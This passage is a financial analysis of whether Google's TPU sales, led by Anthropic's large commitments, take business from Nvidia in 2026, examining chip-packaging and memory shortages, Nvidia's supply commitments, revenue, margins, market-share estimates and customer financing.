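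Anthropic's share would drop below half only if the other buyers committed more than $222 billion, and they have disclosed far less than that so far. Huang's claim about outside demand was therefore mostly right in April and still largely right in the autumn, though "100%" was an exaggeration.

An analyst's estimate in Parekh's chart implies that this will change, with TPU sales reaching $138 billion in 2028. If Anthropic spreads its payments evenly, including those for the later TPUs, it will pay roughly $70 billion to $76 billion that year, or a little over half of the total. Other buyers combined would then have to spend almost as much as Anthropic. But Parekh does not say whether the estimate includes the TPUs Google buys for itself, and Anthropic's payments are rent, which is not directly comparable to sales.

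Relying so heavily on Anthropic is a risk for the TPU business. If Anthropic's growth stalled, Google and Broadcom would have no other outside customer of similar size to take its place. Nvidia also depends on a few very large buyers, but it has more of them that could make up the difference if one bought less.

### OpenAI's commitment to Nvidia

The strongest evidence that Nvidia's other customers are staying also involves OpenAI. Parekh reports that in August 2026, Huang wrote that OpenAI had committed to spend roughly $600 billion on Nvidia's servers through 2030. That is nearly three times Anthropic's firm commitments to TPUs by the estimate above, over a shorter period. Nvidia is also backing OpenAI's planned site in Ohio, which will use only Nvidia's chips, with credit support worth over $100 billion.

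The $600 billion figure comes from the seller, and Parekh doesn't say how much of it OpenAI must pay if its plans change. Even so, it makes OpenAI a poor example of a company leaving Nvidia. A purchase large enough to transform the TPU business could still have little effect on Nvidia's. If OpenAI moved $60 billion of that spending to TPUs, Google would gain its second-largest outside customer, and Nvidia would keep 90% of the promised spending.

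### Buying chips from a competitor

Many companies that could use TPUs in very large numbers compete with Google. ServerNews' *OpenAI собралась закупать ИИ-чипы Google, чтобы меньше зависеть от Nvidia* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Google are rivals in AI products and search, though they increasingly do business together. A week before the report about TPUs, OpenAI announced that it would sell access to its models through Google's cloud.

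Buying from a rival has several disadvantages. The customer's money helps finance Gemini's development. Google's engineers may learn about the customer's models while tuning them for TPUs. And when chips are short, Google has to choose between its own needs and its customers'. It faced that choice in October, when a shortage of computing was limiting use of its new model, Gemini 4 Argon. 网易 also reports that Google planned to use more computing from other companies in the fourth quarter. Nvidia doesn't sell a rival chatbot, so it has less reason to keep chips from an AI lab.

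Buying TPUs through Broadcom makes Anthropic less dependent on Google, which is also its competitor. Once Anthropic's leased racks are running in buildings that Google doesn't operate, Google can't reassign them to Gemini and can see little of the work they do. But Google still designs the next generation of TPUs and writes much of the software. Broadcom also supplies Google, and the companies have not said whether Google's or Anthropic's orders come first if TSMC can't make enough chips for both.

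Customers who don't want to run their own racks or deal directly with Google, a competitor, could contract with Oracle, which would operate the TPUs for them. Google would still decide how many TPUs Oracle gets. EconoTimes reports that Google justified the deal by saying that demand for AI computing exceeds what any single cloud provider can offer. By that reasoning, Oracle mainly provides extra space for TPUs.

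Banks, trading firms and most other companies don't compete with Google, so the obstacle hardly affects them, but their orders are much smaller than those of AI labs. Relying more on AI labs would make Google's TPU business more dependent on sales to its rivals.

### Other custom chips

A company can reduce its dependence on Nvidia by using chips other than TPUs, such as Amazon's Trainium. But as Huang pointed out, Trainium's growth also depends heavily on Anthropic.

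OpenAI has developed an inference chip called Jalapeño with Broadcom. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's chip team, used to work on TPUs at Google. In October, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI planned to start using its own chips by the end of the year. According to CBINEWS, Oracle plans to deploy Jalapeño as well as TPUs and chips from Cerebras, a smaller accelerator company. OpenAI said in August that Jalapeño ran some open models faster than competing chips, but its performance in large deployments is still unproven.

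These chips compete with TPUs as well as Nvidia's GPUs. If Jalapeño works well, OpenAI may want TPUs only until Broadcom can supply enough of OpenAI's own chips.

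## Do TPU sales replace Nvidia's sales while chips are scarce?

TPU sales mostly did not replace Nvidia's sales in 2026. Nvidia had more orders than it could fill, so when one customer chose TPUs, another bought the GPUs. But TPUs and GPUs depend on the same factories and memory suppliers, so a large TPU order can limit how many GPUs Nvidia makes. Nvidia has guarded against this by reserving supplies years ahead. Shortages seem to have hurt Google's plans more than TPUs have hurt Nvidia's.

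### The argument from scarcity

Suppose Nvidia can make 100 GPUs and its customers want 120. If one customer buys TPUs instead of 10 of those GPUs, the others still want 110 and Nvidia still sells 100. This is the argument that Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein made in April, and it holds only if:

- customers want more GPUs than Nvidia can make;
- the next customer in line pays as much as the one who left;
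- making the TPUs uses up nothing that Nvidia needs for its GPUs.

The evidence of excess demand is strong, though most of it comes from Nvidia. In NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, Colette Kress, then the finance chief, forecast that revenue would grow about 70% in the fiscal year ending in January 2028. She called this "a supply-constrained outlook" and said customers' forecasts implied that revenue would double. On these figures, for every $100 of sales this fiscal year, customers wanted to buy $200 next year and Nvidia could supply $170. They could therefore move $30, or 15% of their planned purchases, to TPUs without reducing Nvidia's sales. Kress expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least the end of January 2028.

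Demand may exceed Nvidia's supply by less than it appears. Buyers often overstate their needs in a shortage, hoping for a larger allocation. Nvidia also helps fund some of the demand, since Kress expected roughly a quarter of next year's business to come from AI labs that Nvidia supports with its own balance sheet. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Nvidia had raised its growth forecast by November, so it expected to fill more of the orders than it had expected in August.

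Jensen Huang told Patel in April that Nvidia fills orders "first in, first out" and never sells to the highest bidder, though it may serve someone else first if a customer's data center isn't ready. So when a customer leaves the queue, its GPUs go to another buyer, probably at the same price.

The weak point is the assumption that TPUs use up nothing Nvidia needs.

### What TPUs and GPUs both need

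According to Epoch AI, Ironwood uses TSMC's 3-nanometer process, while Blackwell uses an older one. Vera Rubin also uses the 3-nanometer process, so Nvidia's newest GPUs compete with TPUs for wafers more directly than Blackwell did. In the April interview, Patel cited SemiAnalysis estimates that AI chips would take 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometer output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. AI companies can still outbid phone makers for the remaining wafers at 60%, but at 86% they can expand mainly by taking wafers from each other or waiting for new factories.

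Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor wafers. Packaging and memory were therefore the main limits on chip supply that year. The 12% covers several generations of TSMC's technology, so it isn't directly comparable with the 60%.

Analysts' estimates for 2026 give Nvidia most of TSMC's CoWoS packaging:

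| Company | CoWoS wafers in 2026 | Share of TSMC's total |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 800,000–850,000 | about 60% |
| Broadcom | about 240,000 | about 17% (implied) |
| MediaTek | 18,000 | about 1% (implied) |

The Nvidia and Broadcom figures come from INDmoney's *TSMC’s Monopoly Isn’t Chips; It’s the Glue Holding AI Together*, which cites Morgan Stanley for the 60%. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC’s Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead* gives the same number of Nvidia wafers but cites the trade newspaper DigiTimes, so the two reports may not be independent. Broadcom also needs its wafers for the chips it makes for Meta and OpenAI. The MediaTek figure is a JPMorgan projection reported by iTiger, and it rises to 55,000 in 2027.

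Estimates of how the companies divide the memory are less precise. A Rubin GPU and a TPU 8i carry the same amount of memory, though not necessarily of the same grade, and the same few companies supply it. Kress said memory prices had risen more than Nvidia expected and were "headed even higher into next year", largely because of the AI buildout. TPU orders add to demand for memory, so they can raise Nvidia's costs even when they don't replace an Nvidia sale.

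Huang told Patel that shortages of chips and packaging last two or three years at most, but that energy shortages take longer to resolve. By September, Google was linking TPUs into systems of up to a million chips, and *Google scales TPU systems to 1 million chips* (Lin, 2026) described power as the bottleneck.

### An example with a fixed number of packaging slots

Suppose TSMC has 80 packaging slots, each of which holds one chip, and uses 60 for GPUs and 20 for TPUs. Each GPU draws two kilowatts and each TPU draws one, so together they need 140 kilowatts. Customers would buy as many GPUs as Nvidia could supply. Google then orders 10 more TPUs.

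| Case | Packaging slots | TPUs | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the order | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| Slots stay fixed and the TPUs get 10 of Nvidia's | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| Google pays another company to add 10 slots | 90 | 30 | 60 |
| Slots are plentiful, but power stays at 140 kilowatts | more than enough | 30 | 55 |

If the number of production slots is fixed, each extra TPU means one fewer GPU, however many customers are waiting. If the TPU order itself creates new capacity, Nvidia loses no sales. If power is the limit, two TPUs replace one GPU because each TPU draws half as much power.

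In reality, packaging capacity is growing fast. Epoch AI puts TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, and Zeng (2026), of the research firm IDC, reported in March that TSMC had raised its target to 125,000. But Nvidia can still lose sales to TPUs while capacity grows. If the slots in the example rose from 80 to 120 and 10 of the new ones went to TPUs, Nvidia would sell 90 GPUs, 30 more than before but 10 fewer than it could have sold without the extra TPUs.

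Intel is the clearest case of packaging capacity outside TSMC. James (2026), in *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs*, says TSMC had sold all its CoWoS capacity through 2027 and Google had reserved Intel's competing technology, EMIB, for 2028. Shilov (2026), in *Intel's EMIB packaging gains traction*, adds that Google reportedly chose EMIB for a next-generation TPU. TPUs packaged by Intel would leave TSMC's packaging slots to others, but they would still need memory and a powered site.

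Huang had said in April that CoWoS supply was in "fairly good shape". Nvidia had already booked more than half of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, so it could have enough supply even if TSMC was sold out.

### How each side secures its supplies

Nvidia's promises to buy parts and manufacturing capacity grew about fourfold between January and October 2026:

| End of quarter | Nvidia's supply commitments |
|---|---|
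| October 2025 | $50.3 billion |
| January 2026 | $95.2 billion |
| April 2026 | about $119 billion (implied) |
| July 2026 | $279 billion |
| October 2026 | $390 billion |

These figures appear to measure the same thing. NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2026 Results* calls the $95.2 billion "total supply-related commitments" and lists inventory separately, as Nvidia did the quarter before. A figure of $145 billion that circulated in May is not comparable because it includes inventory, as Financial News' *Nvidia's Supply Chain Investment Just Crossed $145 Billion* (2026) explains. Nvidia put its inventory at $25.8 billion, and subtracting that amount gives the table's estimate for April.

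GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2'26–FY'27 earnings* separates the July figure of $279 billion from Nvidia's cloud contracts and guarantees. Shilov reports a larger October total of $540 billion, which adds commitments to customers. Schilling's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* also describes the October figure of $390 billion as supply commitments.

*엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달* (정, 2026) reports that the July total came mainly from long-term memory contracts with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Higher memory prices and longer contracts probably explain part of the fourfold rise in dollars, so the rise doesn't mean Nvidia has secured four times as many chips. Kress said the largest amounts fall in the first three years.

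Still, few competitors could make promises on this scale. Huang told Patel that suppliers expand for Nvidia because they trust it to sell what they make. Nvidia also pays for some of the expansion. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) reports that the company is spending billions to add and reserve capacity through 2028 at nearly every stage of production. In November, Nvidia announced that this included packaging at Amkor and SPIL, alternatives to TSMC's packaging lines.

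Nvidia reserves powered sites too. Its exclusive deal for OpenAI's Ohio site covers about 4.25 gigawatts, according to Nvidia. With limited exceptions, OpenAI can't replace GPUs with TPUs there, even if it comes to prefer TPUs.

Nvidia has committed to buy from its suppliers, while Broadcom's Supply Assurance Agreement commits it to supply Google with rack parts. Broadcom's filing doesn't mention reserved wafers, packaging or memory, and the agreement won't increase TPU output if TSMC has no spare capacity. The estimate of 240,000 CoWoS wafers is better evidence of what Broadcom has secured.

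### Shortages have already changed Google's plans

Rallies' *Google Slashes 2026 TPU Target 25% Due to Taiwan Semiconductor CoWoS Bottleneck* reports that Google cut its 2026 target from four million TPUs to three million because it couldn't get enough chip packaging. Rallies cites only unnamed industry reports, but the lower number is plausible because an August forecast described in Duprey's (2026) *Google TPU Volume Could Triple to 8.8 Million by 2027* implies a starting point of about 2.9 million.

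If the cut happened, Nvidia's reservations probably kept some TPUs off the market, which is the opposite of what Nvidia's shareholders feared.

Anthropic's 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs could take roughly 300,000 wafers of packaging capacity, a little over a third of Nvidia's 2026 allocation. This estimate assumes that Anthropic needs about 3.5 million TPUs and that each wafer yields about 12, which would be the case if Broadcom and MediaTek used all 258,000 of their 2026 wafers for three million TPUs. The true number could be lower, because some of Broadcom's wafers go to other chips, or higher if the newer TPUs are larger. TSMC would spread the packaging over several years as its capacity grows.

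Forecasts for later years rose during 2026. Morgan Stanley had expected about five million TPUs in 2027, well below the 8.8 million in Duprey's article. In July, TechSpot's *Google plans to produce up to 15 million AI chips by 2028* (2026) reported even larger plans. These figures are for the TPUs Google wants, and it may not get them all.

In November, the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo reported that Google had cut its 2027 plans for the TPU 8i series by about a million chips, or roughly 20%. According to 钛媒体's *郭明錤：谷歌预计将调整TPU 8t与8i系列2027年出货比重*, Google planned to make more of the TPU 8t instead, though it had not settled the details. The total number of TPUs may therefore not fall by a million. Kuo attributed the change in plans to tight supplies and limited data center power.

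Kuo says Broadcom designed the 8i and MediaTek designed the 8t, while heise online reports the reverse. If Kuo is right, the change moves work from Broadcom to MediaTek. It wouldn't free much capacity for Nvidia, because the 8t also needs wafers, packaging and memory.

### If demand slows

The argument from scarcity fails once Nvidia can fill every order. In the opening example, if customers want only 95 GPUs and one of them replaces 10 of those with TPUs, Nvidia sells 85. With enough supply, buyers could also choose the cheaper chip for each job instead of taking whatever was available.

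Existing contracts would also matter more, because a company with too much computing power would first use what it has to pay for anyway. Anthropic, for example, would probably keep its TPUs and give up the Nvidia GPUs it rents from SpaceX. Nvidia wouldn't lose those sales, because SpaceX has already bought most of the hardware. But SpaceX would have to find other users for its GPUs, and those GPUs would compete with new ones from Nvidia.

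Nvidia would also have to honor its supply commitments. In early 2025, when the US government restricted exports of its H20 chip to China, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for excess inventory and purchase obligations. If 5% of the $390 billion became useless, Nvidia would lose $19.5 billion. It might prefer to cut its prices, since selling GPUs for less would be better than paying for memory it couldn't use. Lower prices would make it harder for TPUs to win customers on cost, but Nvidia would earn less on each GPU.

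### What would show displacement

Rising TPU shipments don't prove that Nvidia is losing sales, and Nvidia's growth doesn't prove that it isn't. Better evidence would be:

- a customer cancels or reduces a GPU order and installs TPUs in the same building;
- TSMC or a memory maker gives Broadcom or MediaTek capacity that Nvidia had tried to buy;
- GPU rental prices fall while TPUs remain sold out;
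- unsold GPUs pile up at Nvidia while Google still has a waiting list.

Nvidia's inventory rose to $32 billion in the July quarter, but Kress said this was in preparation for the launch of Vera Rubin. The increase would suggest lost sales only if inventory stayed high relative to sales after Nvidia had the new systems in full production.

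## Have Nvidia's sales, market share or margins suffered since April 2026?

Nvidia's sales have not suffered. They doubled in the year to October 2026, and in November the company raised its growth forecast for the following year. Its gross margin is about to fall by roughly three percentage points, but mainly because memory has become more expensive. Its share of the world's new computing capacity is harder to measure, and could fall in 2027 even if revenue grows as fast as Nvidia expects.

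### Sales before and after the deal

Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January, so its fiscal 2027 covers most of calendar 2026. The deal became public three weeks before the end of the April quarter, too late to affect that quarter's shipments much.

| Quarter ended | Revenue | Data-center revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $46.7 billion | $41.1 billion | 72.4% |
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion | $51.2 billion | 73.4% |
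| January 2026 | about $68 billion (implied) | $62.3 billion | 74.8% (forecast) |
| April 2026 | $81.6 billion | $75.2 billion | 74.9% |
| July 2026 | $96.2 billion | $89.0 billion | 75.0% |
| October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $107.6 billion | 74.8% |
| January 2027 (forecast) | $130 billion | | 71–72% |

Most of these figures come from Nvidia's own releases, including its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*. The revenue for the January 2026 quarter follows from *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026), which puts growth from that quarter to the $130 billion forecast at about 90%.

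Nvidia's revenue has grown by 18% to 20% every quarter since October 2025, with no visible slowdown after April 2026. In the October 2026 quarter, Nvidia beat its own forecast of $108 billion by about 7%.

Nvidia's forecast for the January 2027 quarter is 12% above the October quarter, but TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* shows that the January quarter includes an extra week. Revenue per week would rise by only about 4%. If Nvidia beats this forecast by 7% too, weekly revenue would rise by about 12%, which is still slower than before. Nvidia says it can't get enough parts to fill its orders, so a slowdown of that size doesn't point to TPUs in particular.

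In November, Colette Kress raised the growth forecast for fiscal 2028 from 70% to 75%, Wheatley reports. Adding the forecast for the January quarter to the three quarters already reported gives about $424 billion for fiscal 2027, so 75% growth would bring fiscal 2028 to about $741 billion. Revenue roughly doubled in fiscal 2027, so the growth rate would fall, but the annual increase in revenue would rise from about $208 billion to $318 billion.

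### Are hyperscalers buying less?

If custom accelerators were replacing Nvidia's GPUs, the effect should appear first in Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers, because Google, Amazon and Microsoft have their own chips. Nvidia reports its data-center sales to hyperscalers separately from sales to other customers, such as smaller cloud companies, governments and other businesses. The October figures come from secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

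| Quarter ended | Hyperscalers | Other data-center customers | Others' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | $43.1 billion | $32.2 billion | 42.8% |
| July 2026 | $48.7 billion | $40.3 billion | 45.3% |
| October 2026 | $60.1 billion | $47.5 billion | 44.1% |

In the July quarter, Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers grew by 13%, while sales to other customers grew by 25%. In August, Kress expected other customers to drive growth again in the October quarter, but sales to hyperscalers grew faster, by 23% compared with 18%.

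Over the full year to October, hyperscalers' purchases still grew more slowly, rising by about 71% while the others' nearly tripled. The gap is consistent with hyperscalers meeting some of their needs with their own chips, but it could also mean that the smaller clouds started from a low base.

The venture investor Tunguz (2026), in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, argues that Nvidia faces a dilemma because hyperscalers can pay for their GPUs but are building chips to replace them, while smaller clouds and AI labs build no competing chips but need Nvidia's financial help. However, some labs, including OpenAI, are developing chips. Tunguz attributes the second group's smaller share in October to tighter financing terms, but a 1.2-point change in one quarter is weak evidence for that, especially as sales to both groups rose.

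The two categories also overlap, because hyperscalers rent GPUs from smaller clouds and Nvidia counts those GPUs as sales to the smaller clouds. In the July quarter, Nvidia also moved one company from the second category to the first.

Amazon's orders are stronger evidence. Kress announced on Nvidia's August call that Amazon, which designs its own Trainium chip, will deploy another two million Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028. Meta, which reportedly considered TPUs in 2025, also plans to deploy more of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, according to TechPowerUp. Both companies could still buy large numbers of other chips, but they are not abandoning Nvidia.

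### How a smaller rival can grow faster and fall further behind

Google Cloud's revenue and Nvidia's both rose by 103% year over year in the latest quarter. Google Cloud's increase was about $15.6 billion, while Blackwood (2026) calculates in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* that Nvidia's was $58.8 billion. Google Cloud also sells much more than TPUs, so its increase overstates the growth in TPU revenue.

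Broadcom is a closer match because it sells custom accelerators. It expects about $115 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2027 financial year, which ends around the start of November 2027. That is less than a sixth of the $741 billion Nvidia expects for roughly the same period.

Broadcom then expects its AI chip revenue to double in 2028, which would add another $115 billion. Starting from $741 billion, Nvidia would need to grow only about 16% to add as much. If it grew 30%, it would add $222 billion, and its lead over Broadcom would widen by $107 billion even though Broadcom grew more than three times as fast.

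### Why estimates of Nvidia's share range from 81% to 90%

Estimates of Nvidia's share of the accelerator market range from about 81% to about 90%. Most of that difference can come from whether an analyst counts custom accelerators. Suppose that in one year customers spend $360 billion on Nvidia's accelerators and $40 billion on GPUs from AMD and other companies. Google, Amazon and Meta also pay their design partners $45 billion for custom accelerators, most of which they use themselves. Nvidia's share is 90% without the custom accelerators and about 81% with them.

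| What counts as the market | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|
| Only chips that any company can buy | 90% |
| The same, plus custom accelerators at the price their owners paid | 81% |
| The same, with custom accelerators valued at twice that price | 73% |

Because Google gets its TPUs so cheaply, the last row is a better estimate of how much business Nvidia has missed, though it depends heavily on the assumed price difference.

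Nvidia's data-center revenue includes networking equipment and CPUs as well as accelerators, so dividing all of it by the whole market's accelerator sales overstates Nvidia's share.

No good figure exists for inference alone. Blackwood points out that Nvidia does not report training and inference separately. When an analyst asked in August about Nvidia's share of inference, Jensen Huang talked about how many kinds of work its systems can do and gave no number. Kress said Nvidia was "growing share" as more people used AI models, also without giving a number.

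### An estimate in gigawatts

Comparing capacity in gigawatts avoids the problem of price. On the August call, Nvidia estimated its revenue opportunity at $25 billion per gigawatt for Blackwell and $40 billion for Vera Rubin. Its data-center revenue for the three quarters to October was about $272 billion, including about $20 billion for Vera Rubin. At those rates, it supplied about 10.6 gigawatts. Google reportedly planned to make three million TPUs in 2026. If each draws one kilowatt, that is about 2.3 gigawatts over nine months.

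The same method suggests that Nvidia will supply roughly 17 gigawatts in 2027 if 93% of its forecast revenue comes from data centers, as in October, and all of that is for Vera Rubin. Forecasts for TPUs that year range from about five million to 8.8 million.

| Period | Nvidia | TPUs | Nvidia's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine months to October 2026 | 10.6 GW | 2.3 GW | 82% |
| 2027, low TPU forecast | 17.2 GW | 5.0 GW | 77% |
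| 2027, high TPU forecast | 17.2 GW | 8.8 GW | 66% |

Nvidia's share of all new capacity is lower than this, because the table leaves out Amazon, AMD and every other maker. If they supplied another two gigawatts in the nine months to October, Nvidia's share would have been 71%.

Nvidia could therefore grow by 75% and still lose share in gigawatts, because it expects to earn much more from each gigawatt. The $40 billion per gigawatt is the weakest number in the estimate, because it depends on customers buying Nvidia's networking, processors and extra inference chips along with the GPUs, and because SemiAnalysis estimates that total equipment cost per watt barely rose between Blackwell and Rubin. If Nvidia earned $30 billion per gigawatt instead, it would have to supply 23 gigawatts to reach its forecast, and its share would be between 72% and 82%.

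The 2026 row is a fair guide to computing power, because Ironwood and Blackwell do roughly similar amounts of work per watt. For 2027, the comparison depends on how much work the newest TPUs do per watt relative to Rubin, which nobody outside the companies has measured.

### Why the margin is falling

Nvidia's gross margin has stayed within 0.25 percentage points of 75% since the deal. In August, Nvidia forecast a fall to 71–72%, which Kress blamed on rising memory prices. She expected the margin to reach its lowest point in the quarter ending in January 2027 and settle at 72–73% in fiscal 2028, after price increases take effect. In November, Nvidia again forecast 71–72% for the January quarter.

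For example, suppose Nvidia sells a product for $100 that costs $25 to make, and more expensive memory then raises that cost to $29.

| | Price | Cost | Profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $100 | $25 | $75 | 75.0% |
| Memory costs $4 more | $100 | $29 | $71 | 71.0% |
| Nvidia raises the price by $4 | $104 | $29 | $75 | 72.1% |

In the last row, Nvidia earns as much per product as before, even though its margin is nearly three points lower. A margin of 72–73% in fiscal 2028 could therefore mean that Nvidia is passing on the full cost of the memory.

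Competition from TPUs would more likely force Nvidia to cut its prices, but Nvidia is raising them. Competition may still limit how far it raises them. Nvidia would have to charge $116 in the example to get back to a 75% margin, and the risk of losing customers to other chips is one reason not to charge that much. Kress also didn't say how much of the fall in margin came from memory, so some of it may come from the early production of a complicated new system.

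Higher memory prices don't give TPUs an obvious advantage either, because TPUs use the same kind of memory as Nvidia's GPUs. A $2,000 increase in memory costs would add 8% to the cost of a $25,000 TPU but only 4% to the cost of a $50,000 GPU.

Nvidia's gross profit should keep rising, from about $87 billion in the October quarter to about $93 billion if it earns a 71.5% gross margin on $130 billion of revenue.

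### How Nvidia helps its customers buy

Nvidia supports demand for its own products in several ways. The figures for guarantees are from October and the rest from Nvidia's August disclosures.

| Form of support | Amount | When Nvidia loses money |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in leading AI labs | nearly $50 billion | The shares lose value |
| Guarantees on data-center sites | up to $118 billion | A partner defaults |
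| Agreements with AI cloud companies | $36 billion | Nobody else rents the capacity |
| Data-center leases meant for others | $20 billion | Nobody takes over the lease |

Nvidia's AI financing guarantees rose by $9.5 billion in the October quarter, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). Most of the total, $105 billion, is for OpenAI's site in Ohio. Patrizio (2026), in *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*, reports that Nvidia had originally considered guaranteeing as much as $250 billion there. The Ohio guarantee covers the land, power and buildings, which OpenAI will lease for 20 years, and Nvidia's exposure shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent. Nvidia expects to earn $150 billion to $200 billion from each generation of chips installed at the site.

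Nvidia had paid nothing under any of its guarantees by October 25, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). The Ohio guarantee can't explain much of Nvidia's 2026 revenue, because the first data centers there aren't expected to be ready until fiscal 2029. It helps secure sales for later years.

Under its agreements with cloud companies, Nvidia promises to rent part of a data center's capacity, because lenders usually want a committed customer before they will finance the data center. In return, Nvidia gets a share of the rent above an agreed minimum. Kress said this means Nvidia gets "paid twice", for the hardware and then from the rent. But if demand is poor, Nvidia has to pay for the use of chips it has already sold.

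Nvidia's investments in its customers are the most likely to have raised sales already. Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies in the six months to July 26, compared with $1.2 billion a year earlier (NVIDIA, 2026). If all of that money had been spent on Nvidia's products, it would have paid for 24% of Nvidia's revenue in those months. The true proportion must be well below this, because AI labs also spend money on staff and other companies' chips, and some of the companies Nvidia invests in aren't its customers.

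The value of such a sale to Nvidia depends on whether another customer would have bought the GPUs. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in a laboratory, which spends it all on GPUs that cost $2.5 billion to make. Nvidia has in effect exchanged the GPUs for shares. If the shares become worthless and nobody else wanted the GPUs, Nvidia has lost the $2.5 billion it spent making them. If another customer would have paid cash, Nvidia has given up $10 billion. The second case is more realistic in a shortage like that of 2026, so Nvidia has good reason to choose its investments carefully.

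Nvidia also gave some customers longer to pay. At the end of July, it was waiting an average of 60 days for payment, up from 45 three months earlier, which left about $16 billion more uncollected. Nvidia says the longer terms went to companies with investment-grade credit ratings that had placed very large orders. Tunguz (2026) interprets the terms as help for the buyers filling the gap left by slower-growing hyperscalers, but few AI startups fit Nvidia's description.

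Kress acknowledged on the August call that some people would call this support "circular financing". She replied that the labs' customers were real and growing fast, and that Nvidia could redeploy the GPUs if a lab failed. Redeployment should work if one lab fails while the others are still short of computing power, but it would not help much in a general slump, when several labs would be giving up GPUs at once.

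If labs that rely on Nvidia's financial support make up a quarter of its business, as Kress estimates, they would account for about $185 billion of the fiscal 2028 forecast. If Nvidia lost those sales and nobody else bought the GPUs, its revenue would be about $556 billion, still 31% more than in fiscal 2027. If demand from other customers were as high as Nvidia's August figures suggest, they would buy some of those GPUs, and revenue growth would be closer to 56%.

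Nvidia's sales are therefore strong evidence that AI companies want its GPUs, but weaker evidence that all of them could pay for them without help. The same caution applies to TPUs, because Broadcom has guaranteed much of the debt behind Anthropic's leases.

### Most of the new TPUs have not arrived

Nvidia's share price in November 2026 is poor evidence about its sales, market share or margins. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive that month, and the shares fell for a week before the results. The wider market was also falling in the days before the results, according to International Business Times. Wheatley reports that the shares rose more than 4% in late trading on November 17, after Nvidia published the results and its new forecast.

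The results come too early to show the April deal's effect. Anthropic will start receiving the 3.5 gigawatts in 2027, and deliveries will probably take more than a year. Nvidia's forecast for fiscal 2028 is a little more informative because it reflects customers' buying plans seven months after the deal. But it is Nvidia's own forecast, and the company expects to be short of supply for the whole period, which would hide the loss of one customer's orders.

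Selling 3.5 gigawatts of Vera Rubin would have brought Nvidia about $140 billion in revenue, at its own figure of $40 billion per gigawatt. That is 19% of the revenue it expects in fiscal 2028, or about 9% a year if Anthropic takes delivery over two years. A loss of that size would show clearly in Nvidia's results if it had GPUs left unsold, but not before the quarter ending in April 2027.
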